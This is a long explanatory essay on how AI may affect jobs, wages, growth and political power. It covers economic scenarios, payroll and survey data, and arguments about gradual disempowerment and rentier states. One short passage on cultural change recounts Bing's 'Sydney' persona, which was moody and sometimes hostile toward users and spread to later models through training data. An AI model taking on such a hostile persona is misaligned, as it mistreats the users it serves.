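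The unemployment figure depends on how fast cognitive wages fall. In the main case, employers each year close half of the gap between the actual wage and the wage at which displaced workers could keep their jobs. If wages adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but cognitive workers' pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be almost 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Economists don't agree on how fast wages would adjust. The estimate that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed is therefore much less certain than the finding that, as a group, they would lose a great deal of income.

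Workers don't necessarily do worst when AI is most capable. Korinek and colleagues also modeled the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation, lack of new tasks and difficult job searches. They assumed capital was scarce as well. In this case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. A government would have less money to share out and less growth to point to when asking taxpayers to support compensation.

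### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked them when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Morning Consult also asked how often people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would replace or help workers, and how long someone displaced by it would need to find a job in a new occupation.

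The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only about 40 percent of the work it could do. Respondents also typically expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by a third and automate about half of what it did, and a displaced worker to be out of work for about eight months. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, growth of 5.3 percent a year and 4.6 percent unemployment, all very close to the substantial scenario.

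Respondents weren't asked to predict GDP, though, and their answers varied widely despite the match. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on a task that suited it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time. About 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. The GDP gain implied by their answers ranged from 3 to 19 percent for the middle half of respondents. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. Some others were asked about 2027 instead, and many answered "not sure" to at least one question.

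People also expected much less change in their own jobs than in cognitive work overall. Their answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but the median cognitive worker said it would be able to do tasks that filled 27 percent of their own hours. If 27 percent were right for all cognitive work, AI would be able to do about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. Workers know their own jobs better than a list of eight tasks can describe them, but they may also find it hard to imagine software doing what they do. The survey shows which assumptions people find plausible, but it is weak evidence of how much work AI will be able to do.

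### If people stop spending

In the extreme scenario, firms find buyers for everything they produce. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay published on 22 February 2026, describes a future in which they do not. James van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028. In their preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction". Brady (2026) summed up its premise as AI being "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand".

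In the story, firms replace office workers with AI agents, and the workers cut their spending. Other firms then sell less, so they cut costs by replacing more of their own staff. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reports that by mid-2028 in the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen by 38 percent. The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", which Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) explains as output that appears in the national accounts but no longer passes through the households that used to earn it. Share prices fell after the essay appeared, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

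Unemployment in the essay is lower than the 11.9 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The two scenarios differ in how people use the profits. Every dollar of output is income for someone, so if wages fall while output rises, the owners of capital must be receiving more. Demand collapses only if they spend and invest too little of it. In the extreme scenario they invest heavily, which is why the capital stock grows so much. But if investors lost confidence while millions of people were losing their salaries, consumer spending and investment could fall together, as they did in the 1930s.

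Governments can also replace some of the missing demand. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek argues that if job losses reduced demand in particular sectors, taxes and public spending would be the right response, because interest rates affect the whole economy. The spiral therefore happens only if employers automate and the government fails to replace enough of the lost demand. That makes it less likely than the essay's chain of events suggests, though a divided legislature might well act too late.

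Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor, thinks the essay is too pessimistic about the speed of change. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, written with the law student Akhil Rajan, he notes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. He thinks the essay is not pessimistic enough in other respects. If a few AI companies pulled ahead of the rest, they could charge high prices and keep most of the gains, while the firms that paid them laid off more office workers. If many companies offered similar AI, low prices would spread the benefits, and cheaper goods would help people who had lost their jobs. He thinks current trends point towards competition.

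Korinek and colleagues assume competition in their model, so the price of each task equals its cost and no AI company earns monopoly profits. A monopoly would probably push labour's share below the figures in the table. Rajan also disagrees with them about manual and service workers such as electricians and waiters. He expects displaced office workers to compete for these jobs and drive down pay, starting with the less skilled ones. In the model, pay for all these jobs rises by a third, because a richer economy needs more of this work and few office workers manage to switch to it. Rajan's version becomes more plausible the more time people have to retrain.

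### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out robots by assuming that AI will not take over physical tasks before 2030. Korinek and colleagues end their projections there largely because they don't expect that assumption to hold much longer. The omission matters most for the workers who seem to gain. A young person who trained as an electrician because of the 34 percent pay rise in the extreme scenario would be relying on a result that covers less than four years of a forty-year career.

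The model also makes changing jobs too easy. A software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, despite having no experience. In past studies, displaced workers who found new jobs typically earned 10 to 20 percent less than before, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

Research barely speeds up, even in the extreme scenario. AI makes the economy richer, which funds more research, but by 2030 this has raised the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent. In the model, better ideas don't improve AI, so the feedback loops behind explosive growth can't appear. Any self-improvement by AI has to be entered by hand, as a larger gain per task. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably too low, so the extreme scenario is not an upper limit.

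Politics could push the results in the other direction. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development, but the model accounts for neither. In the extreme scenario, almost a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed while investors' income grows by four fifths. Voters would be unlikely to wait until 2030 to react, and new taxes, job protections or limits on AI could change both the speed of automation and the division of income. The model also can't show whether owners of capital would use their larger share of income to gain political power.

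The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the middle column is not a best guess, and averaging the three would be meaningless. Korinek and colleagues work at or with an institute that belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits when customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy. Some of the starting figures are based on how people use Anthropic's own product. But the equations are public, and anyone can change the inputs in an online version. Someone who thinks the company overestimates AI can enter Acemoglu's numbers and get a result close to his.

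## What do the data show so far?

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027, so today's data can't show which is right, but they can show whether anything has begun to move towards a break. So far, firms are adopting AI steadily and total employment is holding up. The most worrying trend is among people in their early twenties.

### How many firms use AI?

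The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. When the series began in September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share had risen to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025, the bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the measured rate jumped to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the rate jumped because firms now counted AI they used in marketing, administration and finance. A chart of the whole series should therefore not be read as showing a sudden surge in adoption at that point.

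Growth has been gradual under the new wording, and AI has so far spread no faster than firms expected. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms expected the share to reach 22 percent within six months, and by July it was about 22 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption matched the plan by the end of June.

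Large firms are much more likely to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 percent of firms with 250 or more employees use it. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the winter figure from 18 percent to 32 percent. Use is higher still among individual workers, at close to half in surveys.

If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach half by early 2031. If it instead keeps growing by the same proportion each month, it will reach half in spring 2029. Electricity took ten years to go from a quarter to half of the power used in American factories, so AI could make a similar gain two to four times as fast. But this comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user if one employee drafts letters with AI, while a factory had to install motors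 to use electricity. The Census series is moderately good evidence that the transition has been smooth so far, but it doesn't measure how much work each firm gives to AI, which matters more for jobs and output.

### What happens after firms adopt it?

In Denmark, researchers can connect workers' answers about AI with government records of their pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They ran the first survey in late 2023 and the second in late 2024. In the second, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces replied. The records of earnings and hours run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

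Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not. The two groups got roughly the same raises both before and after chatbots arrived, so chatbots probably made little or no difference to pay. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result held even for people who used a chatbot every day and said it made them much more productive.

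Chatbots did change how people worked. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used one on the job and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 percent of users reported new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written, where the employer promoted AI, compared with 8 percent where it did not. A small group moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. This looks like the early part of the productivity J-curve, in which firms reorganise before productivity statistics improve.

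The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had not disrupted work by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the chatbots in the survey mostly answered questions, while today's agents carry out whole assignments. The method can also miss effects that AI has on users and non-users alike. If small shops started writing their own adverts with AI and stopped paying advertising agencies, agencies that use AI and agencies that don't would both lose customers, and a comparison between them would show no effect.

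Evidence about output also favours a smooth transition. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which found that many firms use generative AI but few see much effect on employment or productivity. This is weak evidence, since managers may not notice a gain of a few percent. The gain is easier to see in programming, where the developers in the GitHub study also released more finished software, although releases rose far less than lines of code.

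When Thompson reviewed national figures in May 2026, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work once seemed an obvious target for image-reading software. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), citing New York Fed figures, reports that 4.1 percent of all American workers were unemployed in June. That rules out mass unemployment now, but it doesn't help distinguish between the three scenarios, which all begin with low unemployment. The labour share doesn't yet help either, because in the modest scenario it falls by only 0.6 of a percentage point by 2030, which ordinary business cycles could easily hide.

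### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of disruption comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranks occupations by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and divides them into five groups from least to most exposed.

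Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no sign of mass job losses overall. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. But for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups in 2022, there were only 89 in 2026. In the three less exposed groups, there were 110 for every 100. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, they describe employment of young workers in exposed jobs as 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

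This gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and it held steady or grew where people use AI mainly as a helper. Base pay hardly changed. One explanation is that AI is good at what graduates learn from textbooks and bad at what people learn over years on the job, so a firm can replace some of a junior accountant's work but very little of her manager's. The data separating the two kinds of use come from Anthropic, which had its own model, Claude, classify the conversations.

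Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent shortfall, the missing jobs would amount to at most about 1.2 percent of employment at these firms, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. The gap's growth has also slowed slightly. It widened by an average of nearly half a percentage point a month to reach 15 percent by July 2025, then by four points over the next eleven months. AI improved a great deal in that last year, so if better AI quickly led to fewer jobs, the gap should probably have widened faster.

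Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap, and they list several reasons for doubt. When they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. But if that share mostly reflects how much textbook knowledge a job requires, controlling for it removes part of AI's real effect. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, then fallen back to their earlier position by late 2022. A return to normal would not explain why they kept falling for more than three years afterwards.

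The most serious doubt is whether ADP's customers resemble other American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research by the same economists, traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the Census data. If the survey is closer to the truth, most young workers in exposed jobs had seen little change by 2024.

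### Is remote work to blame?

Jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Software developers are near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, therefore suspect that economists have been blaming AI for remote work's effect on the hiring of inexperienced workers. A new employee who sits beside an experienced colleague is corrected often. At home she has to ask for help, and her manager can't easily see whether she is learning, so a firm may prefer to hire someone who already knows the job.

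Lambert and Schindler tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they looked at each cause separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they looked at both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

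The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

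But remote work can't easily explain everything in the payroll data. Bank tellers and receptionists can't work from home, yet AI could do much of their work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that even among jobs that can't be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the ADP data, and found that exposure to AI still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the position and the worker's history, so neither result refutes the other.

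Remote work may also have prepared firms for AI. Once a manager has turned a junior employee's job into written tasks exchanged by email, she can give some of them to software. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite research suggesting that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, the two explanations would overlap, and no statistical method could cleanly separate their effects.

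The payroll data are weak evidence that AI will break economic and political structures. If remote work is the main cause, we can learn almost nothing about AI from the fall in junior hiring, and managers can repair much of the damage by training new staff better. If AI is the main cause, the fall is an early sign of displacement, but it would still be weak evidence of a break, because even a smooth transition can include a hard decade for one group of workers.

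### The class of 2026

Irene Chang graduated from Georgia Tech in May 2026 with an industrial engineering degree. She told KERA News that she had sent about 450 applications since the previous September, had around 19 interviews and received no offers. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7 percent in June, well above the rate for all workers, and many graduates blame AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 with earlier summers. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when many graduates are looking for their first job. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared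 with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

Another September paper, from the Census Bureau, is more worrying. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares graduates by subject and reports that those whose degrees led to the most AI-exposed work had a 5 percentage point drop in employment at first and a 13 percent drop in earnings. Part of the loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, which helps to reconcile the two papers. A computer science graduate who manages a shop doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she earns less than she would have as a programmer. An average over all graduates will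 also show little effect if those in exposed subjects do badly while nurses and teachers find work as usual.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, shows that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so something else is probably making it harder for young people in general to find work. Firms of all kinds have been hiring and dismissing fewer people since 2022, which protects existing workers but hurts people without jobs. Overall, the graduate data fit a smooth transition somewhat better than a break, with real losses for people who chose the wrong subject at the wrong time.

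### The numbers that are rising fast

Unlike these employment figures, measures of what AI can do show rapid improvement. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite tests of software engineering on which the best AI score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. They also cite a later set of professional tasks on which AI matched or beat experienced people nearly half the time. AI can also handle much longer tasks than the chatbots of 2023 could.

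Like the bar exam result, these scores are better evidence about AI's capabilities than about its economic effects. If AI had stopped improving, slow adoption would be a good reason to expect small effects for a long time, but the scores show that it is still improving quickly. Each year's adopters get a more capable system than the last, and a survey of what chatbots did in 2024 is out of date almost as soon as economists finish analysing it.

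Investment in AI is also growing much faster than anything in the employment data is changing, with the world's AI computing capacity rising about 3.3-fold a year. This shows that investors have high expectations of AI, but they also had high expectations of railways and the internet shortly before shares in both crashed. The investment can also make AI's contribution to the economy look larger than it is. If a company builds a data centre for $1 billion and spends $600 million of that on imported chips, the project adds $400 million to national output in the year of construction, whether or not anyone uses the computers.

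AI developers' revenue is more informative than their spending, because customers choose to pay. But a dollar a law firm pays for AI is a cost to the firm, and the economy gains only if the firm produces more or spends less on something else. Revenue figures can also mislead, because private companies often quote "annualised" revenue, meaning the latest month multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $1 billion last month can report annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if it received only $7 billion over the past year. Journalists often get these numbers from unnamed people who may want investors to hear them. Fast revenue growth is moderate evidence that AI is useful to the firms that buy it, but weak evidence that it will transform the rest of the economy.

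### Why slow effects fit both scenarios

The productivity shortcut used earlier implies that AI's total effect should still be small. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people were using AI for 1.4 percent of paid work in mid-2026. With the 30 percent savings per task from their modest scenario and labour's 60 percent share of costs, the gain is 0.014 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percent. The American economy normally grows that much in about six weeks. Nobody could detect such a gain in national statistics, because the government's revisions to them are larger than that. Both camps should therefore expect average growth in 2026.

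A simple projection shows how long the two scenarios would remain hard to tell apart. It assumes that in the modest scenario, AI's share of paid work rises by the same amount each year and reaches 4 percent by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the share multiplies by the same factor each year and reaches 30 percent by then.

| Mid-year | AI's share of paid work, modest | Productivity gain, modest | AI's share of paid work, extreme | Productivity gain, extreme |
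|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2027 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 2028 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| 2029 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| 2030 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 30.0% | 5.4% |

The table uses the same saving per task in both columns to isolate the effect of wider use. With the extreme scenario's larger savings, the gain in 2030 would be about 15 percent. But even on the steep path, AI would have raised productivity by only about half a percent by mid-2027, and the difference between the two columns would still be too small to detect. AI's share of work would have to slightly more than double every year to reach 30 percent. The Census measure of AI use among firms is growing much more slowly, though a firm that already uses AI could double the work it gives to AI without changing its survey answer.

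People who expect a slow transition think AI's effects will catch up with its abilities only as fast as organisations can change. The Danish workplaces, where people had new tasks but the same pay, seem to fit this view closely.

People who expect AI to break existing structures can point out that jobs consist of linked steps. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will complete only about 35 percent of claims without an error, so a person has to check them all and the firm saves little. At 99 percent per step, it completes about 90 percent of claims without an error, and the firm may need far fewer clerks. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a tool that barely affects employment into one that replaces most of a department, even when years of employment figures have shown little sign of the change.

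That argument depends on how reliable AI is, and Narayanan's team found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. If this continues, clerks will keep checking claims for some time. But a firm needs AI to be reliable only at the jobs it hands over, and AI could become reliable enough at customer support or bookkeeping long before it is reliable enough on average across tasks.

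## Would people keep political power if their work lost its value?

Governments have long needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and people have used that need to win voting rights, schools and pensions. Some researchers fear that if AI became reliable enough to take over most jobs, this leverage would fade and most people would lose political power, even if nobody staged a coup.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

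*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to rulers' dependence on their subjects. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to open schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards and officials, who may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him.

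Taxes give people leverage too. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. A government that relies on these taxes has to care whether people have jobs and are healthy enough to do them. If most of its revenue came from a handful of AI companies, it would have more reason to care about the companies. Dorrell warns that it could then respond to a narrower set of corporate interests, even if it shared the money widely.

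### When a threat of revolt works

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), turn this leverage into a model. A small elite sets taxes, and everyone else has no vote but can revolt. In the simplest version a revolt always succeeds, the elite lose everything, and the upheaval destroys part of the country's income. The threat of revolt is credible when

θ > µ

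Here θ is the elite's share of income and µ is the fraction of income that a revolt would destroy. Suppose a country's income is $100, of which the elite receive $40 and the citizens $60. A revolt that destroyed $30 would leave $70 for the citizens, which is $10 more than they had before, so the elite have to give them at least $10 to prevent it. If the elite are a tenth of the population and the government shares out tax revenue equally, a tax of one third is just enough, ignoring collection costs, because the citizens pay $20 and get back $30.

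Now suppose that AI runs most production and much of the policing. The elite's share rises to $55, but a revolt would destroy $70.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Elite's income | $40 | $55 |
| Citizens' income if they accept it | $60 | $45 |
| Income that a revolt would destroy | $30 | $70 |
| Citizens' income after a revolt | $70 | $30 |
| Must the elite concede? | Yes, at least $10 | No |

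The citizens are poorer than before and have more to complain about, but they would lose $15 by revolting, so the elite can ignore them. The outcome changes because a revolt now destroys more. If it still destroyed only $30, the elite's larger share would make the threat of revolt stronger, and the elite would have to give up $25.

Automation would not necessarily make a revolt more destructive. Owners might lock the software that runs a factory, leaving rebels with useless machines. But rebels who captured working machines might keep them running without the old managers, and a revolt would then destroy less than it does today. Policing has a clearer effect, because it can make a revolt more likely to fail. A revolt that would leave the citizens $60 if it succeeded, but has only an even chance of success, is worth $30 to them on average. Better surveillance could therefore deter a revolt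 as effectively as the threat of ruined factories.

The model also explains why elites have sometimes granted votes instead of money. Protest movements fade quickly. A depression may bring crowds onto the streets, but once the crowds go home, the elite can cancel whatever it promised. Citizens who expect this may refuse a temporary payment and insist on the vote, which lets them set taxes in later years too. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, cite their earlier evidence that democratisation in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden was largely a response to unrest and the threat of revolution. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

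These cases concern how democracies begin. For countries that already have elections, the more relevant part of the theory is that the rich may want to take power back because voters tax them. The temptation is greater in unequal societies, where voters want higher taxes, and during recessions, when the rich have less income to lose from the turmoil of a coup. Argentina introduced effective voting for all men in 1912 and then had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that better education for the poor can protect democracy by raising their earnings, which reduces the demand for redistribution. If AI made most skills worthless, education would no longer offer that protection.

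### How influence could drain away

Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea of leverage from government to the economy and culture. They argue that all three serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because none of the three can function without people. A firm or government that lets people starve therefore harms itself. A city has cafés because its residents want coffee and can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody needs their work.

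The process starts with competition between firms. A company whose managers review every decision by an AI system will be slower than a rival that trusts the system. A firm can also copy a good AI worker in minutes, while a person needs years of training, and firms that employ people must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules. Families and firms may then stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which would leave fewer capable people and make the next replacement easier.

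At first, most people might not mind losing influence. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer through investments or government payments while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing expensive while films and online companionship cost almost nothing.

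Culture could change in a similar way. Until now every belief or custom has needed people to pass it on, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could spread ideas without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Later models learned from news stories and posts about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting would make even another company's model behave the same way. The episode did little harm, so it is weak evidence of danger, but it shows that AI output can shape culture and return to AI through the training data.

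Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Elections would continue, but voters and even politicians would understand less of what they were choosing between. Police with good enough software could predict and prevent protests. Crime might fall and public services might improve, which would make the change hard to oppose.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an institution people expect to correct the others can also be influenced by them. Governments regulate harmful industries, for example, but the paper cites tobacco companies, which used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also create a new weakness. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it no longer needs citizens' taxes, and they depend on it more than ever. The state could then easily punish protesters by withholding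 their payments.

The early steps are more convincing, since firms already replace people when it is profitable. The later ones require companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI as well as tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor think the law can require a responsible person to stay in charge, and a country could enforce that rule even if it slowed growth somewhat. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to weaken such rules. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

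### When the money no longer comes from people

In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people both because people make them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley technology companies pay high salaries, and some even do their employees' laundry, because skilled staff could otherwise leave for a competitor. States fund schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property produce more that the state can tax.

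AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners, then lay off increasingly senior staff. States would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for schools. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards those figures as a sign that the curse had begun.

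The second reason, people's ability to threaten those in power, depends on who has the weapons. Drago and Laine note that bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth spread more widely. AI would resemble bronze if only a few organisations could afford the systems that matter in a conflict, and iron if cheap systems were nearly as good. The cost of any given level of AI ability falls quickly, which suggests AI is more like iron, but the newest systems remain expensive.

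Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the loss, but they distrust any arrangement in which people live comfortably only as long as others allow it. One objection is that a society rich enough to support everyone would have no reason to neglect anyone, but greed and rivalry between states have not faded as the world has become richer.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that states have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until democracy began to spread about two centuries ago. Some ancient Greek cities were close to democratic for a couple of hundred years, but that trend reversed. Garfinkel thinks a major decline of democracy is more likely than not over the coming centuries.

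He draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain the recent rise. In farming societies, the rich owned land, which a government of the poor could easily divide. Factories were harder to split up, and their owners could threaten to build the next one abroad, so industrialists had less to fear from voters. They also benefited from public schools because they wanted educated workers. Crowded cities and mass armies made ordinary people harder to ignore.

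Automation could undo most of this. If nobody worked, people would live on welfare payments or investments, and those on welfare would have strong reasons to demand a larger share of the wealth. The rich would gain nothing from educating them and would have little to fear from strikes or draft dodging. The rich would therefore have more reason to end democracy and would risk less by doing so.

The historical count is weak evidence on its own, because industrial economies are also only about two centuries old and few people expect them to disappear. It matters more if democracy depends on conditions that automation would end. Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that industrialisation helped democracy begin by changing where people lived and what work they did, and raising living standards. Automation could destroy the jobs while leaving the cities and the wealth. Garfinkel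 himself warns that theories about why democracy spread are hard to confirm.

### What oil states show

Countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest real test because their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross reported that oil states in the developing world had become about 50 percent more likely to have autocratic rulers than countries without oil. He argued that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, spend generously and hide part of its budget, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government.

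Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had disputed the general claim a year earlier. Comparing oil countries with other countries can mislead, since many oil producers were poor or badly governed before drilling began. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using records going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the same data did show an effect after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

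If Ross and Andersen are right, a resource weakens democracy when the income from it goes to the government. AI profits go to companies first, so a close parallel would require the state to tax those profits heavily, own the companies or fall under the companies' influence. The dispute also means that the oil curse is at most a tendency of uncertain size and can't support a confident forecast about AI.

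Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. In research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that Drago and Laine quote, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, early childhood deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

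Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies faced credible threats, so they bought support with hospitals, schools and other public services. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's condition better than it fits a theory based on revenue alone. It also makes the comparison more worrying for a world with automated policing, because Oman's rulers made concessions to people who might have overthrown them. Many Gulf citizens now live well but can't vote out their rulers, which resembles relative disempowerment.

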